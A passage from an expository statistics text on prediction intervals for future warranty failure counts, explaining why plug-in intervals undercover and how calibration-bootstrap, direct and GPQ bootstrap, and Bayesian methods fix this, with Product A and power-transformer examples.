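The estimate of p has variance gᵀVg/n, and about n[1 − F(t_c)] units are still at risk. The predicted count is the estimate of p times the number at risk, so its estimation variance is n[1 − F(t_c)]² × gᵀVg. The binomial variance of the future count is n[1 − F(t_c)] × p(1 − p). Dividing the estimation variance by the binomial variance gives v₁, and n cancels, as λ did for the constant rate. When events are rare and the rate is constant, v₁ is h/t.

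As n grows, the coverage of an uncalibrated upper bound tends to

Φ(z/√(1 + v₁)),

where z is the normal point for the nominal level, 1.645 for a 95% bound. Tian and colleagues write this limit as an integral, which reduces to the expression above. Lower bounds have the same limit. A 95% bound has a limiting coverage of 93% if v₁ is 0.25, 88% if it is 1 and 77% if it is 4.

As v₁ grows further, the coverage of the upper bound falls towards 50%, whatever the nominal level. Estimation error becomes much larger than chance variation, so the future count is about equally likely to lie far above or far below the prediction, and the upper bound holds only when the count lies below. An interval contains the count only if both of its bounds hold, so its coverage falls towards zero. At a v₁ of 100, a nominal 95% interval contains the count only about 15% of the time.

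The problem also occurs when units enter service on different dates. Tian and colleagues extend the result to such fleets, where the future count has a Poisson-binomial distribution.

### Why the proof works

Let m be the number of survivors and p̂ the estimate of p. For a large m, the future count is approximately

mp + W√(mp(1 − p)),

where W is a standard normal variable that represents chance. The uncalibrated upper bound is approximately

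mp̂ + z√(mp(1 − p)).

Using p̂ instead of p inside the square root makes no difference in the limit, because p̂ is close to p. The estimation error matters in the first term, where m multiplies it.

Now subtract mp from both expressions and divide by the standard deviation √(mp(1 − p)). The count becomes W. The bound becomes z plus the quantity

√m(p̂ − p)/√(p(1 − p)).

The error p̂ − p shrinks like 1/√n, but √m grows like √n, so their product does not shrink. It behaves like √v₁ × Z, where Z is another standard normal variable, independent of W because randomness in the future failures does not affect the past data.

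The bound is therefore high enough when W ≤ z + √v₁ × Z, or equivalently when W − √v₁ × Z ≤ z. The left-hand side is normal with mean zero and variance 1 + v₁, so the limit is Φ(z/√(1 + v₁)). To remove the shortfall, the forecaster would need an estimate of p whose error shrinks faster than 1/√n, which standard estimates do not achieve.

### The ratio for Product A

For Product A, v₁ is slightly below 1. Based on the fitted Weibull curve, uncertainty about the curve's height at month 48 contributes about 0.40, the ratio of the 32 expected future failures to the 80 past ones. Uncertainty about its shape contributes about 0.56. A constant-rate calculation would have given h/t = 12/48 = 0.25, making the problem look much milder. Estimating an additional parameter either increases the estimation variance or leaves it unchanged.

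With v₁ at 0.96, a nominal 90% interval has a limiting coverage of about 76%. The interval from 23 to 42 has slightly higher coverage, roughly 79%, because using whole numbers makes it slightly wider than a continuous interval.

If the company had put a million units into service instead of 10,000, it would have seen about 8,000 failures by month 48, but v₁ would still be 0.96. If it had kept the 10,000 units and waited until month 96 to forecast the next 12 months, it would have seen about 229 failures by then, based on the fitted curve, and v₁ would be about 0.43. The limiting coverage of the 90% interval would rise to 83%, still seven points too low.

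### Prediction problems where the simple interval works

Statisticians long regarded the uncalibrated interval as a reasonable large-sample method. Starting with David Cox in 1975, they showed that its coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Hall, Peng and Tajvidi (1999) even argued in *On prediction intervals based on predictive likelihood* that the uncalibrated interval can be preferable to some more elaborate methods in practically important cases.

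In *Prediction and asymptotics* (1996), Barndorff-Nielsen and Cox set out an expansion that gives the 1/n rate. The conditional coverage of a bound is a smooth function of the estimated parameters, so slight overestimates and underestimates change it in opposite directions, and these changes nearly cancel on average. The remaining coverage error comes from the estimate's bias and variance, which are both proportional to 1/n.

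In their simplest example, a forecaster has n measurements from a normal distribution with a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, and predicts one more. The difference between the new measurement and the sample mean has variance 1 + 1/n, so 1/n replaces h/t in the coverage formula. A nominal 95% interval has 93.8% coverage with ten measurements and 94.9% with a hundred.

For a forecast of the total of m further measurements, the ratio would be m/n. It goes to zero as n grows if m is fixed, but stays constant if m grows in proportion to n. Tian and colleagues state in their 2021 review that the uncalibrated method likewise works for Poisson and binomial counts only if the future sample is small relative to the past one.

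In their 2020 paper they make the distinction precise. Let G(y; θ) be the true probability, given the past data, that the future quantity is at most y, and let G(y; θ̂) be the same probability with the estimate in place of θ. A prediction problem is regular if the largest gap between the two over all y,

max |G(y; θ) − G(y; θ̂)|,

tends to zero as n grows, for every estimate that converges to the true θ.

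Predicting the lifetime of one new unit of Product A is a regular problem because G is the Weibull curve F, which stays the same however many units the data include. As the estimated shape and scale approach their true values, the estimated curve approaches the true curve, and the prediction bounds approach those computed from the true curve.

For a future count in the same group, the gap does not tend to zero. The distribution G is now binomial with m trials, and it changes as the group grows. Suppose the estimate of p is too high by 0.0001. With 9,920 survivors, the predicted count is too high by one failure, while the standard deviation from chance is 5.7. With 992,000 survivors, it is too high by 99 failures, while the standard deviation is 57. The estimate therefore has to become more precise as the group grows just to keep the error in the predicted count from growing relative to the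 standard deviation.

The largest gap therefore stays random even in very large samples. By Theorem 1, it behaves like 2Φ(√v₁|Z|/2) − 1, with Z standard normal. (The published theorem has the sign reversed, which would make the gap negative.) With the v₁ of Product A, the gap would be 26 percentage points or more in half of all data sets.

The 1/n result and Theorem 1 are both correct, but they concern different problems. Barndorff-Nielsen and Cox assume that the past data hold a lot of information while the quantity to predict has a fixed size. They mention but set aside the case in which the two amounts are "large and comparable", which includes counts in the same group.

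How often an uncalibrated interval misses depends on the size of the estimation variance relative to the chance variance, and this ratio can differ between two people who use the same data. Suppose that one customer owns 100 of the 9,920 surviving units of Product A. The customer's ratio is about 100/9,920, or roughly 0.01, times the manufacturer's. An uncalibrated interval for the customer's failures is almost as good as one from the true parameters, but the manufacturer's uncalibrated interval for the total misses more than twice as often as it should. Using the same units for both the data and the forecast is not the cause, because the interval also fails in the constant-rate example, where the past and future counts are independent.

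### What warranty software reports

Minitab, a widely used statistics package, fits a lifetime distribution to warranty data and reports the predicted number of failures with a "95% Poisson CI". In its *Example of Warranty Prediction*, 69 of 12,000 compressors have failed, and the company ships 1,000 more each month. The *Table of predicted number of failures for Warranty Prediction* gives 78.5 further failures within five months, with limits of 62.1 and 97.9. The accompanying text presents these limits as a prediction interval, since it says the engineer can expect between about 62 and 98 failures.

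They do not allow for estimation error. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Warranty Prediction* describes them as confidence limits for the expected number of failures, under the assumption that failures follow a Poisson process with a constant rate. The only quantity from the forecast that enters them is the predicted number s. OriginLab, whose graphing program Origin has a similar tool, writes the formulas out in OriginLab's *Algorithm*. The 95% limits are

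½χ²(0.025; 2s) and ½χ²(0.975; 2s + 2),

where χ²(q; d) is the value that a chi-square variable with d degrees of freedom stays below with probability q. With the one-month prediction from Minitab's example, 13.107 failures, these formulas reproduce Minitab's limits of 7.00 and 22.37.

The formulas are the standard confidence limits for a Poisson mean when s is an observed count. In a warranty forecast, s is the output of a fitted model, but the formulas leave out the standard errors of the model's shape and scale. A forecast of 78.5 failures would therefore have the same limits whether the model was fitted to 69 past failures or 6,900.

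The limits are therefore wrong as a confidence interval for the expected number of failures, since such an interval should narrow as past failures accumulate. As a prediction interval for the actual number, they are close to the uncalibrated interval, which runs from about 62 to 96 for a Poisson count with a mean of 78.5. The predicted number of failures in the compressor example is also larger than the 69 the company has seen so far. Even if the engineer knew the Weibull shape exactly, the ratio of estimation variance to chance variance would be about 78.5/69, or 1.14, and a nominal 95% interval would cover the actual number about 82% of the time. Estimating the shape lowers the coverage further.

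Other packages do include estimation error. JMP's *Computations for Prediction Intervals* (2026) describes a simulation for its reliability forecasts. The simulation draws new parameter values from the approximate normal distribution of the estimates, draws a future count for each set of values, and takes the limits from the resulting counts. JMP distinguishes these intervals from plug-in intervals because they include estimation error.

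## How calibration moves the limits of an interval

Calibration finds the nominal level at which a bound has the desired coverage. In the constant-rate example with equally long past and future windows, the uncalibrated upper bound has only 88% coverage at a nominal 95%, but about 95% coverage at a nominal 99%. A forecaster can therefore compute the 99% bound and report it as a 95% bound.

In large samples that level depends only on v₁, the ratio of estimation variance to chance variance. An uncalibrated bound with normal point z has coverage Φ(z/√(1 + v₁)), so using z√(1 + v₁) in place of z brings the coverage back to the nominal level. The level to ask for is

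Φ(z√(1 + v₁)).

| v₁ | Coverage of an uncalibrated 95% bound | Level to ask for to get 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 93% | 96.7% |
| 1 | 88% | 99.0% |
| 4 | 77% | 99.99% |

Small differences in the level matter a great deal in the last row. If v₁ is 4, a bound at 99.9% has only 92% coverage.

The forecaster can't look up the right row, because v₁ depends on the true parameters. Any practical method has to estimate the level from the same data that produced the forecast.

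### Cox's formula and Beran's simulation

David Cox proposed calibration in 1975 and derived the adjustment with algebra. In their 2021 review, Tian and colleagues show how this works when the future quantity is independent of the past data. An uncalibrated bound at level 1 − α has coverage of about 1 − α + c/n, where n is the sample size and c depends on the bias and variance of the estimates. If c is negative, the forecaster raises the level by |c|/n.

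Suppose a forecaster has ten measurements from a normal distribution with a known standard deviation and an unknown mean, and wants an upper bound for one more measurement. The uncalibrated 95% bound has 94.16% coverage. The formula gives a shortfall of 0.85 percentage points, so the forecaster uses a nominal level of 95.85%, which raises the coverage to 95.08%. With a hundred measurements, the adjustment cuts the coverage error from 0.085 percentage points to less than 0.001.

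For most models there is no convenient formula for c. Rudolf Beran's *Calibrating prediction regions* (1990) replaced the algebra with a simulation, called a parametric bootstrap. The computer draws new data sets from the fitted model, refits the model to each one, and counts how often a bound at a given level would have held. Escobar and Meeker applied simulation-based calibration to censored lifetimes and to the number of future failures, using Product A as an example.

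One way to find the level by simulation is trial and error. Rao (2025), in *Prediction Interval and its Calibration*, describes a search that starts with a 95% bound, averages its conditional coverage over 10,000 simulated data sets, and raises the level until the average reaches 95%. Rao's data are the lifetimes of 40 mechanical switches, 37 of which failed during the test. The uncalibrated 90% interval for the life of one more switch runs from 1.26 to 3.38 million operations, and the calibrated one from 1.22 to 3.49 million. The calibrated interval is only 7% wider because a single lifetime varies so much by chance that estimation error adds little.

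The forecaster can also adjust the number of standard errors between the prediction and each limit. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data* does this for counts that vary more than a Poisson model allows. It searches for each limit's number separately because such counts have a longer upper tail than lower tail, and using the same number for both limits would leave too many counts outside the interval on one side.

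### The algorithm for counts

A forecaster can avoid the search by recording, in each simulation, the level at which the bound would just have held. Tian and colleagues (2020) call their version for future counts the calibration-bootstrap method, which has six steps for Product A.

1. Fit the Weibull distribution to the real data, as for the uncalibrated interval. This gives the survivors' 0.00323 chance of failing in the next 12 months.
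2. Draw 10,000 new lifetimes from the fitted curve and censor them at 48 months. The number of simulated failures, r*, will usually differ from 80.
3. Refit the Weibull distribution to the simulated data and compute a new chance of failure, p*.
4. Draw a future count y* from the binomial distribution with 10,000 − r* trials and probability 0.00323. Then compute u*, the probability of a count of y* or lower in the binomial distribution with the same number of trials and probability p*.
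5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 B times to collect B values of u*.
6. Find the 5% and 95% quantiles of these values. They are the adjusted levels for the 95% lower and upper bounds. Read the bounds off the original binomial distribution, with 9,920 trials and probability 0.00323, at those levels.

The simulation treats the fitted curve as the truth, so step 4 draws the future count with the fitted probability, 0.00323. It computes u* with the refitted probability, p*, because a forecaster inside the simulation would have only the refitted curve.

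Suppose that one simulated data set has 71 failures and a refitted probability of 0.0027, and that the future count is 38. The refitted distribution has a mean of about 27, so 38 is far into its upper tail and u* is about 0.98. The 95% upper bound from these simulated data is 36, which is below 38, and only a bound at about 98% or more would have covered the count. If the simulated data had matched the original, with 80 failures and a probability of 0.00323, the same count would have given a u* of 0.87 and fallen below the 95% bound of 42. In a data set with 90 failures and a refitted probability of 0.0037, a future count of 27 gives a u* of about 0.06.

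Apart from the effect of counts being whole numbers, the share of u* values at or below a given level is the simulated coverage of an upper bound at that level. The 95% quantile of the u* values is therefore the level that the trial-and-error search would reach, and it can be found in one pass. The same values also give the adjusted level for every other nominal level and for the lower bounds.

Simulation noise adds a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points to the coverage with 10,000 repetitions and about one point with 500. Rao gives 10,000 to 50,000 as the usual range for B.

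If units enter service on different dates, each simulated data set must have the same entry groups as the real data, with the same sizes and observation times. The future count then has a Poisson-binomial distribution, and the other steps do not change.

### The calibration curve

If the refitted parameters always equalled the fitted ones, the u* values would be spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, and their 95% quantile would be about 0.95. Estimation error pushes the values towards 0 and 1. For Product A, with v₁ at 0.96, about 12% of them should lie above 0.95 and about 12% below 0.05, instead of 5% each.

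A plot of the quantiles of u* is called the calibration curve. The horizontal axis shows the level that the forecaster wants and the vertical axis shows the level to ask for. Without estimation error the curve would be the diagonal. With it, the curve takes the shape of a stretched S that lies below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right. According to the large-sample formula, Product A's curve passes through these points:

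| Level wanted | Level to ask for |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 96.4% |
| 95% | 98.9% |
| 97.5% | 99.7% |

The levels below 50% are for lower bounds. A 95% lower bound normally leaves a 5% chance of a count below it. Calibration moves the bound down to where the fitted distribution leaves only about a 1% chance.

The curve flattens near its ends, and it flattens sooner when the estimates vary more. With very few observed events, it can run so close to 0 and 1 that the computer cannot calculate usable bounds.

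### The calibrated bounds for Product A

Tian and colleagues ran the algorithm for Product A with 10,000 simulated data sets.

| Bound on the failures in the next 12 months | Uncalibrated | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 95% lower | 23 | 20 |
| 90% lower | 25 | 23 |
| 90% upper | 39 | 43 |
| 95% upper | 42 | 46 |

Calibration widens the 90% interval for the future count from 23–42 to 20–46. The cumulative count by month 60 should therefore lie between 100 and 126 instead of between 103 and 122.

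The adjusted levels can also be inferred from the bounds. In the fitted binomial distribution, the chance of at most 45 failures is 98.8% and the chance of at most 46 is 99.2%, so an upper bound of 46 implies a level between the two. The large-sample formula gives 98.9%, which leads to the same bound. The calibrated 95% upper bound for Product A is therefore the same as the uncalibrated 99% upper bound. At the lower end, the chance of 19 or fewer failures is 0.9% and the chance of 20 or fewer is 1.6%, so a tail probability of about 1% gives the lower bound of 20.

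The new interval is 37% longer than the old one, close to the 40% that the factor √(1 + v₁) predicts. The increase is much larger than the 7% for Rao's switches, although Product A's data contain more than twice as many failures. This is because a forecast for the whole group adds up the same estimation error across all 9,920 survivors, while a forecast for one switch includes it only once.

If the fitted parameters were exactly right, the calibrated interval from 20 to 46 would contain the future count about 98% of the time, well above the intended 90%. If the true shape were 1.35 or 1.69 and the curve's height at month 48 were correct, coverage would be about 95%, compared with 85% for the uncalibrated interval. Larger errors, and errors in the curve's height, bring the average coverage down towards 90%. Calibration makes the interval too wide for data sets that give accurate estimates,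 because the forecaster cannot tell which ones they are.

### Why correct coverage needed a new proof

Beran proved that in regular problems, where the estimated distribution of the future quantity approaches the true one as the data grow, calibration reduces the coverage error from order 1/n to order 1/n². Ten times as much data therefore makes the coverage error after calibration about a hundred times smaller, as in the example with ten and a hundred measurements.

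Calibration is exact, for example, when a test of Weibull lifetimes runs until every unit or a set number of units have failed, and the forecaster wants an interval for the lifetime of one new unit. The fitted probability of failure by that lifetime is then pivotal, meaning that its distribution does not depend on the true parameters. Simulating from the fitted curve therefore gives the same calibrated levels as simulating from the true one, and Tian and colleagues' 2021 review shows that the coverage equals the nominal level. Product A's forecast meets neither condition, because observation stopped at a set date and the forecast is for a count in the same group.

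Beran's proof does not cover such counts, because the problem is not regular. Even as the group grows, the count's position in the estimated distribution does not approach a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and the correction stays large. A proof for these counts has to show that the simulation reproduces this uneven spread.

Theorem 2 of the 2020 paper by Tian and colleagues shows that it does. It keeps the conditions of Theorem 1 and adds two about the simulation:

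- In large samples, the refitted parameters vary around the fitted ones as the fitted ones vary around the truth.
- The simulated chance that a unit fails before the date of the forecast approaches the true chance.

Under these conditions, the coverage of the calibrated upper bound and of the calibrated lower bound both tend to the nominal level.

The normal approximation from the proof of Theorem 1 shows why. In a large group, each value u* behaves like Φ(W − √v₁ × Z), where W and Z are standard normal variables, W representing chance and Z estimation error. The quantity in brackets has variance 1 + v₁, so the quantile of u* is Φ(z√(1 + v₁)), which is exactly the level that cancels the shortfall. The simulation does not need to calculate v₁, because the scatter of the refitted parameters already reflects it.

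Theorem 2 gives a limit but no rate, so a forecaster cannot use it to work out how many events are enough. Simulations in the same paper show that the method can be noticeably off with a few dozen events when few units have failed, setting both the lower and upper bounds too low. Tian and colleagues attribute part of the inaccuracy to step 4, which uses the simulated number of survivors, 10,000 − r*, instead of the known number, 9,920.

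### A forecast for 648 power transformers

Data from a real fleet can be much messier than the data for Product A. *Prediction of Remaining Life of Power Transformers* (Hong, Meeker and McCalley, 2009) forecasts failures for an energy company that wanted to plan its spending on replacements. The data covered 710 high-voltage transformers, of which 62 had failed and 648 were still in service in March 2008.

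The company's careful records began in 1980, but 441 of the transformers had entered service before then. Transformers that had failed before 1980 were missing from the records, and nobody knew how many there were. Statisticians call such data left-truncated. Unlike a censored unit, which appears in the data with an incomplete lifetime, a truncated failure doesn't appear at all. Treating the old transformers as an ordinary sample would make the fleet look more durable than it was, because only those that had lasted until 1980 were on record.

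The likelihood can allow for this with a conditional probability. A transformer that entered service in 1950 and failed in 1990 contributes

f(40) / [1 − F(30)],

the density of failure at age 40 given survival to age 30, because the company would have had no record of it otherwise. A 1950 transformer that was still running in 2008 contributes [1 − F(58)] / [1 − F(30)].

Hong and colleagues also split the transformer fleet into two groups at 1987, because engineers told them that manufacturers had built older transformers with a large safety margin and had later cut costs. The older group had a Weibull shape of 2.2 and a scale that depended on the cooling system. The newer group had a shape of 5.0, so its failure rate rose much more steeply with age. Its scale was about 19 years for one manufacturer and 29 years for the others.

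Seven transformers had failed within five years of entering service, probably because of defects. Hong and colleagues treated them as censored at the time of failure, since they wanted to model ageing and assumed that no defective units remained. They also left one manufacturer's 28 transformers out of the fit, because heavy truncation had produced an implausible falling failure rate, but included its surviving transformers in the forecast. The final fit therefore used 49 of the 62 failures, 39 in the older group and only 10 in the newer one.

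#### Simulating with random weights

The parametric bootstrap did not suit these data because it would have needed a model of when transformers entered service and when observation of each one began and ended, and Hong and colleagues lacked that information. The usual alternative, drawing transformers at random from the data with replacement, could have produced data sets with too few failures to fit the model.

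They used a random weighted bootstrap instead. In each repetition, they gave every transformer a random positive weight with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and raised that transformer's factor in the likelihood to the power of its weight. A failure with a weight of 2 counts as if it had happened twice. They then maximised the weighted likelihood to get a new set of parameters. Because the weights are all positive, no repetition is left without failures. Hong and colleagues tried several distributions for the weights and found that the intervals hardly changed.

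To calibrate the forecast for a given date, they took these steps:

1. For each of the 648 transformers, compute the chance of failure by that date from the fitted curve for its group and its current age.
2. Draw a failure or a survival for each transformer with that chance, and add up the failures.
3. Find where this total falls in the distribution of the count under one set of reweighted parameters.
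4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with each of the other sets, and use the quantiles of the results as the adjusted levels.

Here the number of transformers at risk stays at 648 in every repetition, whereas the number of survivors varies in the calibration-bootstrap method. The difference disappears in large samples, and Tian and colleagues state that their theory covers the transformer intervals.

Hong and colleagues computed 90% and 95% intervals for the cumulative number of failures at the end of each month over ten years, both for the whole fleet and separately for its 449 older and 199 newer transformers. The company also received intervals for the remaining life of individual transformers. Many were too wide to show when a unit needed replacing, but they helped to rank units for inspection.

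#### Testing the assumptions

The calibrated intervals assume that the Weibull model and the split at 1987 are correct, so Hong and colleagues repeated the forecast with other choices. Replacing the Weibull distribution with the lognormal, another common lifetime distribution, made little difference for the older group but somewhat lowered the predicted number of failures for the newer group. The newer transformers had been in service for about 20 years at most, so a ten-year forecast extends well past the ages at which their failures have been observed.

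Moving the dividing year also mainly affected the newer group. With a split at 1990, one of the newer group's subgroups had a single failure, and the intervals widened as the forecast went further ahead. Hong and colleagues kept 1987, which was relatively pessimistic compared with the alternatives.

Each repetition of the calibration refits the parameters but keeps the same groups, distribution and excluded failures. The analysts chose all of these partly by looking at the data, and they might have chosen differently with another sample of transformers. The interval does not include that uncertainty. Hong and colleagues warn that uncertainty about the model can outweigh statistical uncertainty, especially in large samples.

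They also checked the model by moving the forecast date back to 1994, predicting the fraction of transformers that would fail by 2007, and comparing it with an estimate that did not assume a Weibull distribution. The two agreed reasonably well, and the small disagreement in the newer group was well within the prediction bounds.

The check provides little evidence about the coverage of the ten-year forecast, because the model had already been fitted to the failures it was used to predict. A proper test would have fitted the model only to data from before 1994, but there were too few failures for that, so Hong and colleagues used parameters estimated from all the data. The agreement does show that the Weibull curves describe the recorded failures adequately.

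### Errors that remain after calibration

Calibration corrects the average coverage over many data sets, but any one interval can still have poor conditional coverage. For a 95% upper bound in a large group, the conditional coverage is Φ(z + √v₁ × Z) before calibration and Φ(z√(1 + v₁) + √v₁ × Z) after it, where Z is the standardised estimation error. For Product A, where v₁ is 0.96, these formulas give the following shares of data sets.

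| Conditional coverage of the 95% upper bound | Share of data sets, uncalibrated | Share of data sets, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Below 95% | 50% | 25% |
| Below 90% | 36% | 15% |
| Below 80% | 21% | 7% |
| Below 50% | 5% | 1% |

One in fourteen calibrated bounds still has less than 80% conditional coverage, but very high conditional coverage in other data sets offsets these cases in the average.

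More data do not remove this spread for counts in the same group, because v₁ does not shrink as the group grows. In regular problems the spread does shrink, but calibration does not make it shrink faster. *Calibrating prediction regions* shows that, to a first approximation, the adjustment does not change the spread of the conditional coverage. Beran (1992), in *Controlling Conditional Coverage Probability in Prediction*, proved that a forecaster can make the error in coverage shrink as fast as any chosen power of 1/n, but conditional coverage usually cannot approach the nominal level faster than 1/√n.

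Calibration also assumes that the fitted family of distributions is correct. If a Weibull model is fitted but the lifetimes are not Weibull, every simulated data set has the same error, and the calibrated interval for a date far ahead can miss the actual count more often than its nominal level implies.

The adjusted level is an estimate, because the simulation starts from the fitted parameters and not the true ones. This matters little for Product A. The large-sample formula gives a level of 98.9% at the fitted shape of 1.518, 98.7% if the true shape is 1.35, and 99.2% if it is 1.69. Using 98.9% in each case gives a coverage of about 95.6% if the true shape is 1.35 and 94.3% if it is 1.69. The error from not knowing the shape is less than one percentage point, compared with the seven points that calibration removes. However, Product A has 80 failures, and with fewer events the fitted parameters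 and the adjusted level would vary more.

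## Intervals that average over the estimation error

The calibration-bootstrap method keeps the fitted binomial distribution of the future count and takes the limits from more extreme quantiles. A forecaster can instead keep the level at 95% and widen the distribution by averaging the distributions that the count would have under many plausible parameter values. The quantiles of this average, called a predictive distribution, are the prediction bounds.

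### An average of three binomials

For Product A, the fitted chance of failure gives a binomial distribution with a mean of 32 failures in the next 12 months, and estimation error typically shifts that mean by five to six. As a crude model of this uncertainty, suppose the true mean is equally likely to be 25, 32 or 39, which gives it a standard deviation of 5.7.

The uncalibrated 95% upper bound is 42. The chance of more than 42 failures is about 0.1% if the mean is 25, 4% if it is 32 and 28% if it is 39. The average is about 11%, more than twice the intended 5%. The bound must rise to 46 to bring the average below 5%. The same calculation moves the lower bound from 23 to 20. The resulting interval, 20 to 46, matches the calibrated interval for Product A even though the average uses only three parameter values.

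The interval widens because the averaged distribution includes both kinds of error. Its variance is the average variance of the three binomials, about 32, plus the variance of their means, about 33, so the standard deviation rises from 5.7 to 8.

The forecaster has to average the distributions, not the bounds. The three binomials have upper bounds of 33, 42 and 50, whose average rounds to 42 again.

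### The direct bootstrap

In practice, the plausible parameter values come from a simulation. Tian and colleagues call the simplest version the direct-bootstrap method, which works as follows for Product A.

1. Simulate B data sets from the fitted Weibull curve and refit each one, as in the calibration-bootstrap method, to get B chances of failure, p*₁ to p*_B.
2. For each possible count y, compute the average probability

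   G(y) = (1/B) × Σ Pr[Binomial(9,920, p*_b) ≤ y],

   where the sum runs over the B values.
3. The 95% upper bound is the smallest y for which G(y) is at least 0.95. The 95% lower bound is the largest y for which G(y − 1) is at most 0.05.

The two methods take about the same computer time. The direct bootstrap doesn't draw future counts or need quantiles at levels such as 99.99%, where rounding errors can spoil the answer. Tian and colleagues recommend it for general use for these reasons and for its coverage. If units entered service on different dates, step 2 averages Poisson-binomial distributions instead.

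JMP uses a similar method but avoids refitting by drawing the parameters from the approximate normal distribution of the estimates. Each run computes failure probabilities from one set of parameters, draws a count for each forecast period and adds up the counts to get cumulative totals. Because all the periods in a run share the same parameters, a run with a steep failure curve has high counts throughout, just as a real forecast error would carry across periods.

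JMP lets the user draw the counts from a multinomial or a Poisson distribution. The multinomial, which extends the binomial to more than two outcomes, accounts for the fact that a unit can fail in only one period. The Poisson option is faster and suits a large group with a small chance of failure. Both options rely on the normal approximation for the estimates, which can be poor when the data contain few events. JMP also offers uncalibrated intervals, which its *Computations for Plug-In Intervals* (2026) describes as an exploratory tool, suitable for forecasting if the parameter estimates are accurate.

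### Reversing the simulated errors

The direct bootstrap treats each refitted value as a possible true value. But the simulation measures how far estimates fall from a known true value, while the forecaster has only an estimate and needs to know how far the true value might be from it.

Suppose a measurement x equals the true length μ plus a random error Z. The true length is then x − Z, so a forecaster who can simulate the errors should subtract them from x. Adding them gives the same distribution if the errors are symmetric about zero, but a different one if they are skewed or biased.

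A generalized pivotal quantity (GPQ) extends this subtraction to models with more parameters. It is a random variable that stands in for an unknown parameter, built from the real estimates and the estimation errors from an independent copy of the sample. Given the real data, its distribution does not depend on unknown parameters, so it can be simulated.

For the Weibull distribution, the calculation uses μ = log η and σ = 1/β, where η is the scale and β the shape. Let μ̂ and σ̂ be the fitted values and μ* and σ* the refitted ones from one simulated data set. The GPQ-bootstrap method replaces the refitted values with

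μ** = μ̂ + σ̂(μ̂ − μ*)/σ*  and  σ** = σ̂ × σ̂/σ*.

It then computes a chance of failure from μ** and σ** and averages the binomials as before.

Suppose one simulated data set for Product A gives a refitted shape of 1.69, higher than the fitted 1.518, but the same share of failures by month 48 as the original fit. The direct bootstrap adds a binomial distribution with a mean of about 36 failures to its average. The GPQ formulas change the shape to 1.518²/1.69, or 1.36, so the GPQ-bootstrap adds a binomial with a mean of about 28. If the estimate came out too high in the simulation, the real estimate may also be too high, and the true shape would then be lower than 1.518.

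The method works only when the logarithm of the failure time has a distribution with a location and a scale parameter, as it does for the Weibull and the lognormal. The formulas give true GPQs if every unit has failed or if the test stopped at a set number of failures. When observation stops at a set date, as it did for Product A, the GPQs are only approximate.

The direction of the errors matters more when the forecast is for a single new unit. Maximum likelihood tends to underestimate the spread of lifetimes in small samples, and a refit to simulated data underestimates it again. The direct bootstrap uses the refitted value as a plausible value of the spread, while the GPQ formulas reverse the direction of the second error. A review by Tian and colleagues shows that, for a single new unit, the GPQ-bootstrap and the calibration-bootstrap give identical intervals for location-scale distributions,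 with exact coverage when there is no date censoring. The direct bootstrap has a coverage error of order 1/n, like the uncalibrated interval, and did no better than that interval in their simulations with gamma-distributed data.

### Coverage in large groups

For the future count in a group under observation, the direct bootstrap does correct the coverage. Theorem 3 of Tian and colleagues has two parts, both under the conditions of their theorem on the calibration-bootstrap:

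- The coverage of the direct-bootstrap upper and lower bounds tends to the nominal level as the group grows.
- The same holds for the GPQ-bootstrap bounds if the lifetimes follow a log-location-scale distribution whose standard form has a smooth curve.

They also extend both results to groups whose units enter service on different dates.

The normal approximation shows why. Let m be the number of survivors and p̂ the fitted chance of failure. Under one refitted value p*, the future count minus mp̂, divided by the count's chance standard deviation, is approximately normal with mean √v₁ × Z* and variance 1. Here v₁ is the ratio of estimation variance to chance variance, and Z* is a standard normal variable. Averaging over Z* gives a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 + v₁. The upper bound is therefore z√(1 + v₁) chance standard deviations above mp̂, the same as the calibrated bound.

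Replacing Z* with −Z* leaves the average unchanged, so the GPQ-bootstrap has the same limit. The methods give different bounds only when the counts are small enough for skewness to matter.

### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each parameter value is before the data arrive, and combines it with the likelihood to get a posterior distribution. The Bayesian predictive distribution is

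G_B(y) = ∫ G(y; θ) γ(θ | D) dθ,

where G(y; θ) is the probability of at most y events when the parameters are θ, and γ(θ | D) is the posterior given the data D. The direct bootstrap has the same form, with the refitted parameters in place of the posterior. The Bayesian version is much older. Tian and colleagues trace it to a 1774 memoir by Laplace, who derived it for binomial counts.

In the constant-rate example, the past and future windows are equally long and the past count is 80. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice, is here proportional to 1/√λ for a rate λ. The posterior is then a gamma distribution, and the predictive distribution is negative binomial with a mean of 80.5 and a standard deviation of 12.7. Its 95% interval runs from 57 to 107, compared with 63 to 98 for the uncalibrated interval.

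The Bayesian average also gives a usable interval after a past count of zero. The uncalibrated interval then runs only from 0 to 0, and so does the direct bootstrap interval, because every data set simulated from a rate of zero has no events. The Bayesian interval with the Jeffreys prior runs from 0 to 3. If the true expected count is three, its conditional coverage is about 65%, which is poor but far better than the uncalibrated interval's 5%.

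The coverage of a Bayesian interval depends on the prior as well as the model. If the true parameters were drawn from the prior, the coverage averaged over those draws would equal the nominal level, apart from the effect of counts being whole numbers. For particular parameter values, it can be higher or lower. Statisticians therefore look for priors that keep the coverage close to nominal whatever the true parameters are. For one new lifetime from a location-scale distribution, a prior proportional to 1/σ gives exact coverage, again provided that observation did not stop at a set date.

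No such exact result is available for Product A's future count. With many events, the data outweigh any reasonable prior, the posterior has nearly the same spread as the refitted parameters, and the coverage approaches the nominal level. With few events, different priors can give noticeably different intervals from the same data.

### Testing each possible count

Tian and colleagues (2022) proposed a method for predicting future counts. It adds each possible count to the data as if it had already occurred and measures how well the two fit together. The method needs no prior or simulation.

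For a candidate count y for Product A, the computer fits two models to the 80 failure times and y. In the restricted model, one Weibull curve describes both the first 48 months and the next 12. In the free model, the curve describes only the first 48 months, and the survivors' chance of failing in the next 12 is a separate parameter, whose best value is y/9,920. The likelihood ratio is

Λ(y) = (maximum likelihood of the restricted model) / (maximum likelihood of the free model).

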